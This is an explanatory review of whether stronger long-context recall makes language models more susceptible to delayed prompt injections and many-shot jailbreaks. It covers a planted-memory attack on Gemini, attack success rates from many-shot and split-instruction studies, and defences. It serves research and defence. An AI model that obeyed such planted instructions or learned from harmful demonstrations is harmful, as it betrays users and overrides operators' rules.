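# Does stronger long-context recall make language models more exposed to delayed instructions?

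## Delayed instructions and how recall is measured

A large language model writes each reply from the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents, web pages or tool results brought in for the task. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and several leading models of 2026 have windows of one million tokens. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists that figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and Anthropic gives the same figure for its own model in the overview *Claude Fable 5.1*.

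A long context window lets a user ask about the first page of a file after the model has read the last one. It also gives an outsider room to plant a delayed instruction, which takes effect only when a later event or request, called the trigger, meets its condition. During 2026 some models became much better at recall, meaning the ability to find and use a given piece of text from earlier in the context. The usual recall tests do not show whether this has also made those models easier to steer with planted text.

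### A delayed instruction in Google's Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a delayed instruction on Google's assistant Gemini in 2025 and described it in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Gemini had a memory tool that stored facts about the user across sessions. Gemini generally does not call sensitive tools while it processes material from an untrusted source, and this restriction appeared to cover the memory tool.

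Rehberger bypassed the guard by separating the instruction from the action. A user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document leads Gemini to include in the summary a request to save certain false facts if the user replies in some ordinary way. The request stays in the chat, and the memory doesn't change until the user gives such a reply. Gemini then treats the reply as if the user had asked for the memory tool, and saves the false facts. When Rehberger then asked Gemini about one of them, it gave the planted answer.

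Rehberger reported the memory problem in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility that the product team would fix it. According to the post, such manipulation may be infrequent, and Gemini shows a notice when it writes to memory. But a false entry can affect a user's later sessions, so Rehberger recommended requiring the user's explicit confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted material has entered a chat.

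In this demonstration, the trigger came in the user's next reply. Keeping track of text over one turn takes no special long-context ability, so the demonstration shows that delayed instructions can work, but not whether better recall makes them work more often. Embrace The Red predicts that success may become more likely as context lengths grow, because hidden instructions are harder to spot inside long responses. A longer context could therefore raise the danger even if the model's recall did not change, so an experiment that lengthens the context has to separate the effect of recall from the effect of harder detection.

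### The attack vocabulary and the hypothesis

Rehberger's document is an example of prompt injection, in which someone with no authority over a task hides an instruction in material that the model reads to do it. The user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who tries to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Long context windows also matter for jailbreaks, most plainly in many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with such requests. A delayed instruction can be used in either kind of attack. It can also persist after the conversation ends if the assistant saves it in its stored notes, as Gemini did with the false facts.

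Researchers usually score attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 30 out of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate is easy to compare, but it doesn't distinguish between different reasons for failure. In some of the other 170 attempts, the model may have lost track of the planted text. In others, it may have been able to recall the text but continued with the user's task anyway. Better recall would remove only the first kind of failure.

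The hypothesis that stronger recall raises exposure starts from that first kind. A model cannot obey an instruction it has lost, so poor recall is an accidental defence, and each improvement in recall weakens it. The hypothesis is more plausible because users want models to retain early instructions. Someone who tells a coding agent at the start of a session to leave a certain folder alone expects the rule to hold hours later. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI describes earlier models as sometimes losing the original request or earlier constraints when a user sent a new message, and presents Astra as better at keeping them. Training a model to keep following a user's early rules might also make it more likely to follow a stranger's. How much more likely depends on whether the model distinguishes what it remembers from what it has reason to obey.

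### From one needle to a graph

The needle in a haystack is the oldest of the common recall tests. The tester takes a long stretch of filler text, inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth, and adds a question at the end that can be answered only from the needle. If the needle gives a locker's number, the question is what that number is. The tester repeats this with longer filler and at other depths, and records how often the model answers correctly at each combination of length and depth. The design is clean, but the task is easy because nothing else in the text resembles the needle and the question nearly repeats the needle's wording.

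MRCR, short for Multi-Round Co-Reference Resolution, removes that advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the version that OpenAI publishes. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem on one topic, and gets a different response each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the second or fourth. Because several responses fit the same request, the model must also track their order. The hardest setting has eight of these similar responses, called needles. The score, called the mean match ratio, averages how closely the model's output matches the right passage.

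A model that found all eight passages but could not tell their order would have to pick one at random, and would be right about 12.5% of the time. Very low MRCR scores may therefore reflect confusion between similar passages more than failure to find them.

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, requires the model to combine many scattered pieces of information. The tester fills the context with a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. The node names are meaningless strings of letters and digits, so general knowledge doesn't help. In the parents task, the model must list every node that links to a given node. In the breadth-first search task, it must list the nodes at a stated depth, meaning a given number of steps from a starting node. It does this by following every link from the starting node, then every link from the nodes it reaches, and so on. If it misses a link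 early on, it can also miss all the nodes beyond that link.

Because the answer is a set of nodes, GraphWalks uses the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing entries. Let P be the share of the model's listed nodes that are correct, and C the share of the correct nodes that the model listed. Then

F1 = 2PC / (P + C).

If the correct set has ten nodes and the model lists eight, six of them right, P is 0.75, C is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. Reports usually multiply F1 by 100.

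Anthropic changed the scoring and wording of GraphWalks when it ran the test. In many problems the right answer was the empty set, but the published scoring gave zero to a model that correctly returned nothing, so Anthropic awarded full marks instead. It also reworded the search task to request nodes at exactly the stated depth, because the original wording could also mean every node up to that depth and some models had answered accordingly. These changes are sensible, but they mean that GraphWalks scores from different companies may not be fully comparable.

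### Lost in the middle, and the scores since

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues described what was for a while the best-known fact about long contexts, an effect they called "lost in the middle". As *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) summarises it, models often did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context, and much worse when it was in the middle. An attacker's success with a delayed instruction would therefore have depended on where the planted text happened to fall.

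The newer tests emphasize context length and similarity between passages, and developers mostly publish one average score for each range of lengths. The table lists scores for the longest range, roughly in order of the models' release. The MRCR column shows the eight-needle setting for contexts between about 512,000 and one million tokens, and the GraphWalks column shows breadth-first search at one million tokens. A dash marks a missing score.

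| Model | MRCR, eight needles | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 25.6 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 41.2 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 45.4 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 74.3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 68.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | – | OpenAI |
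| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | – | OpenAI |

Scores have risen steeply on both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 on the GraphWalks search task in February 2026, and by June Mythos 5 scored 79.4, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On the easier parents task at the same length, Mythos 5 scored 97.5, compared with 83.3 for Opus 4.8 and 58.5 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's September figures for GPT-6 Astra are close to the maximum on MRCR, at 96.3 in the longest band and 100.0 between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely on language models, took these figures as a sign that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's long-standing problems.

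An average over a length band does not directly show whether a model recalls passages from the middle of a conversation less well, but a very high average limits how much worse its recall there can be. Suppose a third of the passages that GPT-6 Astra had to find were in the middle, and all its errors were on those passages. It would still score about 89 on them. An average of 24.5 sets no minimum for the middle, because a model with that average could score 24.5 everywhere, or zero in the middle and about 37 on the rest.

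A model with a large context window may still recall poorly across it. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, compared models that advertise a window of one million tokens and reported MRCR scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 had scored 98.2% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which led the survey's author to think it nearly unbeatable. Its window ended at 256,000 tokens, so the decline beyond that length became visible only when OpenAI extended the window to a million tokens with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's scores were already lower within its own window, where Anthropic lists it at 63.9 on MRCR problems of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens in an outside evaluation and at 70.0 in OpenAI's own.

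Newer models do not always recall better than older ones. The technology site All Things How, reporting on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, gives MRCR scores that fell between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens, and from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million. Meanwhile, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. General ability and long-range recall can therefore move in opposite directions, which matters when comparing models to test whether better recall increases exposure. If recall alone drove exposure, Opus 4.7 should be harder than Opus 4.6 to steer with an instruction planted far back in the context. But the models also differ in other aspects of their training, so even a clear difference in attack success might not be due to recall.

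Small gaps in these figures deserve little weight. The two measurements of GPT-5.2 just mentioned differ by six points, though the model and the benchmark were the same. Effort settings also affect scores. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at maximum effort than with a fixed budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens, scoring 76.0 against 78.3 on MRCR and 38.7 against 41.2 on the GraphWalks search. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level. Half of the GraphWalks problems in the million-token set are too long for Anthropic's public service, so Anthropic ran them on an internal setting that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's comparison figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's announcement, so the scoring changes may account for some of that model's 34-point deficit to Mythos 5, though probably not all of it.

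The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, omits MRCR and GraphWalks and covers only ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that reproduces the program's behaviour. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Claude Opus 5 85.4%. Anthropic says it chose ProgramBench because the work runs up to the full million-token window and resembles what customers do. That is a fair argument for judging usefulness, but the choice is a loss for studying delayed instructions, because a ProgramBench score mixes recall with programming skill and doesn't show how well the model retained a given early sentence.

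Recall is also no longer limited to the current context window. When a long session fills the window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary and may remove a planted instruction. For Astra in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next. Earlier windows also remain searchable, including messages and tool outputs that are not in the notes. OpenAI launched the feature as an experiment and planned to make it the default within weeks. It is meant to preserve requirements and test results that a summary would have lost. However, injected instructions also tend to arrive in tool outputs, and searching does not by itself distinguish useful text from hostile text.

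### Retrieving a fact and acting on an instruction

MRCR and GraphWalks problems end with a question that states what to look for, such as the fourth poem on a topic. The trigger for a delayed instruction may be a short reply that mentions neither the instruction nor the document it came from, and the attack works only if the model connects the reply to the instruction without being asked. The benchmarks resemble tests of what psychologists call retrospective memory, which is recalling something on request. Following a delayed instruction is closer to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the moment comes.

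A high score could thus overstate a model's exposure, and a low one could just as easily understate it. MRCR is hard because eight passages look alike, while a planted instruction will often be the only one of its kind in the context. A model that confuses the third poem with the sixth may easily recall a lone sentence telling it what to do when the user next mentions an invoice. For such a simple attack, a single-needle test is probably the more relevant measure, and the attacker's chances may have changed much less than the scores, which rose from 24.5 for Gemini 3 Pro to 96.3 for GPT-6 Astra. For an attack that depends on several pieces of text scattered through the context, GraphWalks may be the better guide.

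The benchmarks also don't test whether a model recognizes who has the authority to give it instructions. In a recall test, the user is entitled to the passage they ask for, so the model should reproduce it. When a document contains a prompt injection, the model should read the planted instruction and be able to report that it is there, but not carry it out. A model could do this every time and still score 100 on MRCR.

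Some developers' results show how models use earlier text while doing a task, without being asked to find a particular line. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. When the company had models play the card game Slay the Spire, file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. But the model wrote those notes itself, for its own goal, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a note from a stranger.

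Elder and colleagues at IBM tested more directly whether an instruction's position affects whether models follow it. They built a set of 538 queries, each with ten added instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a required output format. They shuffled the order of the instructions, made smaller versions with two, four, six and eight of them, and ran five open models. Compliance fell as the number of instructions grew. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five, followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 56% to 39%.

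The researchers checked whether this was another case of "lost in the middle", since a longer list puts more instructions in the middle. They found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it. Instructions in the middle were not generally followed less often than the first or the last. Tension between instructions seems to be part of the explanation. Some pairs are possible but awkward to satisfy together, like writing at least 300 words without repeating any, and prompts with more of this tension had lower compliance.

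This experiment used short prompts, so it should not be treated as a long-context test. The instructions mostly concerned format and all applied at once, with no trigger to wait for, and the models were open ones well behind the current leaders. Still, any of these models can easily keep track of ten brief instructions, so forgetting is an unlikely reason for the best of them to miss a third of the list. When a planted instruction has no effect in a long-context experiment, then, this is weak evidence that the model forgot it. The tester has to check separately whether the model could still report the instruction.

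## What reasoning alone predicts

Early text can affect a model's later behaviour in at least three ways. It can contain a dormant instruction, it can contain demonstrations that teach a pattern, or it can be long enough to weaken safety behaviour regardless of its content. Better recall clearly makes a dormant instruction more likely to take effect. It may also strengthen the effect of demonstrations, but it could reduce the effect of length.

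### Three routes from early text to later behaviour

Rehberger's attack on Gemini used a dormant instruction, which has to persist until its trigger arrives. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested whether the delay itself makes a difference. They built 896 pairs of injections. Each pair shared a harmful goal and a document, but one version ordered the action at once and the other made it wait for the user's next message. Across seven models, agents carried out an average of 16.5% of the delayed versions and 2.4% of the immediate ones. Grok-4.20 carried out 34.2% of the delayed versions and none of the immediate ones. The immediate versions also got a second turn and never took effect in it, so the extra turn does not explain the gap. But the trigger was only one turn away, so the test demanded little recall. The spread between models, from 2.1%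 to 34.2%, probably has more to do with compliance than with recall.

Demonstrations work through in-context learning, which doesn't require the model to retain any particular example. Whether recall matters depends on how the model uses the examples. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) removed the 10% of examples most similar to the test question, then separately the 10% least similar, and compared how much performance fell. In classification tasks, removing the similar examples hurt more, which suggests that the models were looking up near matches. In summarisation and most of the mathematics tasks, it made little difference which examples they removed, so the models seemed to draw on the whole set. Better recall should help a model look up a near match, but may do little to help it learn a pattern spread over hundreds of examples.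 We can't tell which kind of task a many-shot jailbreak resembles by reasoning alone, or from the power law that experimenters have reported for added demonstrations, since the shape of a curve doesn't show what kind of learning produced it.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that context length is a primary driver of weaker safety behaviour, even when the context is entirely benign. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples or meaningless text. Attack success depended mainly on length, and in Llama models the harmless examples worked at least as well as the harmful ones. Some of what looks like learning from demonstrations may therefore be an effect of length. However, their main experiments also opened with an adversarial instruction, so the results don't isolate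 the effect of the filler.

If length weakens safety by making a model lose track of its rules, better recall should help. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers masked it so the model could not attend to it. If safety behaviour degrades in the same way, better recall will not repair it. Length might also make the model worse at carrying out a planted instruction, which would hinder an attack.

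### Exposure as a product

A simple model makes the reasoning about dormant instructions explicit. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Let k be the chance that the planted text is still in the context when the trigger arrives. Let r be the chance that the model then recalls it, and c its compliance given recall. Exposure, the chance that the attack succeeds, is

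E = k × r × c.

If a new version of a model raises r from 0.45 to 0.80 while k stays at 1 and c at 0.20, exposure rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Exposure would fall below 0.09 only if c dropped below about 0.11 (0.09 / 0.80). More generally, a new version with better recall is less exposed only if compliance falls by a larger factor than recall rises. A model that already recalls a lone planted sentence 95% of the time can gain almost no further exposure from better recall.

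Security researchers already split attack success like this. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reachability times compliance. Reachability is the share of sessions in which the coding agent opened the file with the planted text, so it is closer to k than to r. Attack success was 44.0% in the least modular code repositories and 26.5% in the most modular. Reachability hardly differed, at 92.1% and 86.0%, while compliance fell from 47.6% to 30.6%. When the researchers buried the text deeper in the folders, much of the drop in attack success came from agents not opening the file. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks through stored memory and separately measures whether the assistant writes the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it.

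There is some evidence that r and c are different. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined the layers of small open models. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could detect from the early layers whether an attack was present, but intervening before layer 19 had a negligible effect on compliance. These attacks were in short prompts with no delay. In *ICLWorld* (2026), which tests whether agents follow a user's rules, GPT-6 Astra picked out the right rule before acting in 97.3% of computer tasks and 98.0% of robot tasks, but succeeded in only 57.7% and 19.6% of the matching runs. Some of those failures must reflect task difficulty, especially with the robot, so they don't measure willingness alone.

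Recall benchmarks may overstate r because their questions prompt the model to retrieve the passage, and a reminder can make a large difference. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), compliance with a formatting instruction dropped by 2–21% when models also had other work to do. Stating the instruction more prominently and adding a reminder restored compliance to 90–100% in many settings.

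### When recall also keeps the guard

So far c has stayed fixed. But a model with better recall also keeps hold of the owner's rules, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, and of the planted text's provenance. Either can act as a guard. Suppose the model recalls the guard with the same chance r, independently of the planted text. Let n be its compliance with the attack when it has lost the guard, and g its compliance when it has recalled it. With k = 1,

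E = r[(1 − r)n + rg].

The r outside the brackets is recall of the attack, and the brackets hold average compliance. Multiplying out gives nr − (n − g)r². At low r the first term dominates and exposure rises. As r grows, the model increasingly recalls the attack and the guard together, and the squared term pulls exposure down. The peak is at

r = n / (2(n − g)),

which is below 1 only if g is under half of n. Otherwise exposure rises all the way to perfect recall.

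With n = 0.6 and g = 0.1, language models with middling recall would be the most exposed. Exposure is 0.135 at r = 0.3, peaks at 0.18 at r = 0.6, and falls to 0.10 at r = 1. Raising r from 0.45 to 0.80, which nearly doubled exposure in the simpler model, now lowers it slightly, from about 0.17 to 0.16. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 still increases exposure, from 0.10 to 0.18.

### How fragile the fall is

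This result depends on several assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, with n = 0.6 and g = 0.1 unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | E at r = 0.3 | E at r = 0.6 | E at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, compliance fixed at 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Guard recalled independently with chance r | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Guard and attack always recalled or lost together | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
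| Guard recalled half as often as the attack | 0.158 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Attacker's wording raises g to 0.4 | 0.162 | 0.288 | 0.40 |
| Guard recalled 95% of the time, whatever r is | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

Exposure falls at high recall in only one row. The guard can still be worth having in the others, since it keeps exposure low in two of them.

The fall also requires a recalled guard to cut compliance by more than half. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, shows that models can recall a constraint without following it. Models revised research proposals while a user pressed for improvements. They could restate the original constraints with 97.3% accuracy, but many of their proposals no longer met those constraints. As judged by Claude Opus 4.6, models restated the constraints correctly but did not fully comply in anywhere from 7.9%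 (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of pressured runs. In most of these cases, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. The pressure also came from a legitimate user, and models might resist a stranger's instruction more.

Day and colleagues come closer to measuring a guard against an attack. When they added an owner's rule against running scripts found in the repository's files, attack success on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. If we use those two figures for n and g, exposure peaks at a recall of about 0.83 and is only about 4% lower at perfect recall, so it roughly levels off after the peak. The true g could be lower, because the model may have overlooked the rule in some sessions.

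Independence is also doubtful, because compaction may remove an early rule and an early attack together, and a demanding task may distract the model from both. Provenance is a separate problem because a model can remember the words and misjudge who wrote them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from style, even when labels around the text identify a different source. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Recalling the words accurately also preserves their misleading style. Delay may make matters worse. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested a model trained to resist injections. It obeyed none of the immediate orders but 11.8% of the delayed ones, always when the trigger arrived. They point out that by then the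 planted text is part of the trusted conversation history.

There is also little reason to expect models to recall the guard and the attack equally well. Many security rules are prohibitions, while a delayed instruction usually demands an action. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that prohibitions fade over a session in some models while requirements mostly hold, which would favour the attacker. Mittal found the reverse: instructions to do something at the end of a response suffered most, with drops of up to 50%, while bans on certain words or on commas were barely affected. They could both be right, because Gamage followed conversations over many turns and Mittal looked at single responses. A delayed instruction demands an action, like the requirements that mostly held in Gamage's study, but the action comes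 late, like those that suffered most in Mittal's.

An attacker can also choose the wording after seeing how a model behaves. Pulipaka and colleagues describe rewording a planted memory to make a later search more likely to retrieve it, which raises r for the attack alone. Day and colleagues expect their protective rule to fail against an attacker who rewrites the planted text, which would mean a higher g. Better recall also makes new attacks practical. In Lee, Wei and colleagues' *Divide and Inject* (2026), adaptive search reached 61.4% success with instructions split across a long context, against 32.8% when the instruction stayed whole. If a model has to recall two pieces independently, the chance of recalling both is r². Raising r from 0.45 to 0.80 then more than triples that chance, from 0.20 to 0.64.

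Owners also have an advantage, because they can put their rules where models give them more weight. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed the same rule either in the user's request or in a document. In one condition, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when it came from the user and in 64.9% when it came from a document. All 12 models broke the rule more often when it came from a document, though for six of them the difference was only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points. This should make models less likely to follow planted instructions too, since those usually arrive in documents.

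No single position is best for every model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared rules in the user's message with rules in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Rules in the user's message worked better for two models and worse for two, with no clear difference for a fifth. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance ranged from 26% for instructions in a tool's description to 65% for repeated ones, but the content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its position. Where a good position works, the model already recalls the owner's rules reliably, so further gains in recall mostly benefit the attack, and exposure is low but rises with r.

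### What each view predicts

These arguments lead to five views that experiments can tell apart. The table's recall column shows what each view predicts when recall changes but the context and the rest of the model stay the same. The length column shows what each view predicts when the only change is added harmless filler.

| View | Attack success as recall improves | Attack success as filler is added | Compliance given recall |
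|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is the bottleneck | Rises in proportion | Falls wherever recall falls | Stays about level |
| Recall also keeps the guard | Rises from a low start, then falls near the top | Depends on whether the model loses the attack or the guard first | Falls as recall improves |
| Perceived authority decides | Changes little once recall is high | Changes little while recall holds | Differs widely between models with equal recall |
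| Demonstrations teach a pattern | Rises mainly if the model looks up similar examples | Changes little if the number of demonstrations is fixed | Rises with the number of demonstrations |
| Length weakens safety | Stays level, or falls if the model had been losing its safety rules | Rises, even with no planted instruction | Rises with length |

More than one view can hold for the same attack. A prompt with hundreds of demonstrations is also a long prompt, and a newer model with better recall has usually had more safety training. A rise in attack success between two models, or between a short context and a long one, is therefore consistent with several views in the table. Compliance given recall separates the first two views most clearly. As recall improves, it should stay level if recall is only a bottleneck and fall if recall also preserves the guard.

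## Experiments that add demonstrations: many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known experiments on long contexts and safety come from Anthropic. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) put up to 256 made-up demonstrations of an assistant misbehaving, called shots, before a new request and measured how often the model complied.

### The 2024 experiments

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model of 2023. Some of the final requests were plainly harmful. Others were yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or innocent questions that the assistant in the demonstrations had answered with insults. The final requests were the same at every prompt length, so easier questions can't explain a rise in success. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for four categories of harmful request.

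| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Getting the model to produce insults took fewer shots, with a success rate above 50% after about eight. On the personality questions, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with around 128 shots on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. But answering yes to a question about psychopathy does little harm by itself, so the results in the table are a better indication of the danger.

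A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases. HarmBench's makers had tried earlier automated attacks on the same model, and the best of those succeeded in 2% of cases.

### The power law

A success rate of zero hides any progress an attack is making. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful response, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is minus the natural logarithm of the response's probability, so it is zero when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. They found that the average NLL follows

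NLL = C × n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of shots. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the NLL falls as shots are added, and K is a floor that remains however many there are. When K is zero, the curve becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C then sets the height of the line, which the paper calls the intercept, and α its slope.

Some invented numbers show how this works. With C = 4, α = 0.4 and K = 0, the chance of the target response is about 2% with one shot, 27% with 16 and 65% with 256. Each doubling of the shots cuts the NLL by 24%, so the gains shrink but never stop. If K were 0.7 instead of zero, the chance could never exceed about 50%. (Because the formula averages logarithms over many requests, converting it back gives a typical chance and not an exact success rate.)

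The same kind of curve appeared when the researchers tested the base model for Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia and logic problems. They took the match as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning. If it does, a model that learns better from helpful examples may also learn better from harmful ones.

But only the form of the curve matches, and the paper's appendix gives two processes that can produce that form. In one, a single component of the model averages information from all the demonstrations, and the average settles as their number grows. In the other, the model gives a smaller share of its attention to the marker that opens every input as demonstrations accumulate. Neither process requires the model to find any particular demonstration, so a power law is weak evidence that recall matters.

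The NLL is also an imperfect measure of an attack's success. For a yes-or-no question, it converts directly into the probability of the answer. For a long response, it adds up over every token of one exact text and stays in the hundreds even when the model complies often. It can also fall just because the model has picked up the style of the demonstrations, which came from the same source as the target responses. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as they added shots, while attack success stayed near zero over most of the range. For Claude 2.0, the two measures moved together, as the table shows.

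### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety training, using both imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. In the invented example, raising C from 4 to 6 lowers the chance of the target response from 27% to 14% at 16 shots and from 65% to 52% at 256. To get back to 65%, the attacker needs about 2.8 times as many shots (1.5^(1/0.4)), or roughly 705.

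A lower slope would protect much better. If training halved α to 0.2 and left C at 4, the attacker would need 256², or 65,536, shots to reach 65%. The researchers therefore tried to lower the slope by training models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten shots. In tests with up to 30 shots, again only the intercept changed. The researchers accept that a higher intercept may be enough when the context window is short. But windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more in little over a year, and combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak made the attack work with fewer shots.

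A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), did flatten the slope. It reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper response. (Panickssery also worked on the 2024 paper.) After training, extra shots no longer made the harmful response more likely on three of four test sets. With 48 shots, judges had found 96–97% of the original model's replies inappropriate on the insult set and 44–46% on one set of harmful questions. They found at most 3% of the trained model's replies inappropriate on either set.

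The trained model mostly stopped copying harmful examples but could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, so training can reduce the misuse of in-context learning without removing the ability. This is encouraging because the 2024 paper had warned that protecting a model might damage in-context learning in general.

It is less clear whether the slope would stay flat in longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the set, and tested on no more than 48. The 2024 study tested at three times the length used in its training, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including attacks with altered speaker labels in the training. On their fourth test set, the curve still sloped in the attacker's favour, and they projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 shots.

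### Larger models learned faster

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones generally needed fewer shots to reach a given chance of a harmful response, and their slopes were steeper. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, suggests that this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, and so would pick up a harmful pattern sooner. This is the closest early evidence that capability and susceptibility rise together. Because the models came from one family, the comparison is also cleaner than one between different companies' models.

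However, the experiment varied model size and did not measure recall. A larger model might remember early text better, generalise better from examples, or both. Larger models also do not always show a steeper slope. In the paper's appendix, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on a set of school mathematics problems. On both, one slope fitted every model size, and larger models started from a better level. That pattern did not hold for the psychopathy questions.

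Kim and colleagues found that attack success fell with model size in the Qwen family but rose in the Llama family. With a plain instruction and 512 harmful demonstrations, which took up about 128,000 tokens, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests for Qwen2.5-7B, 22% for the 14B model and 4% for the 72B model. It never succeeded on the 3B and 8B Llama models, but it succeeded on 78% of requests for the 70B model. The models within each family differ in more than size, but these results make it hard to treat susceptibility as a simple consequence of scale.

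### Defences that add text to the prompt

Anthropic had more success changing the prompt than training the model. With 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Claude 2.0. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this rate only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic describes these defences as classifying and modifying prompts, but the paper reports the 2% figure for the added warning, without a classifier. The test covered deceptive requests according to the paper's main text, but all four categories according to its appendix. The 61% baseline fits the appendix better, since the four rates at 205 shots in the table above average 59%.

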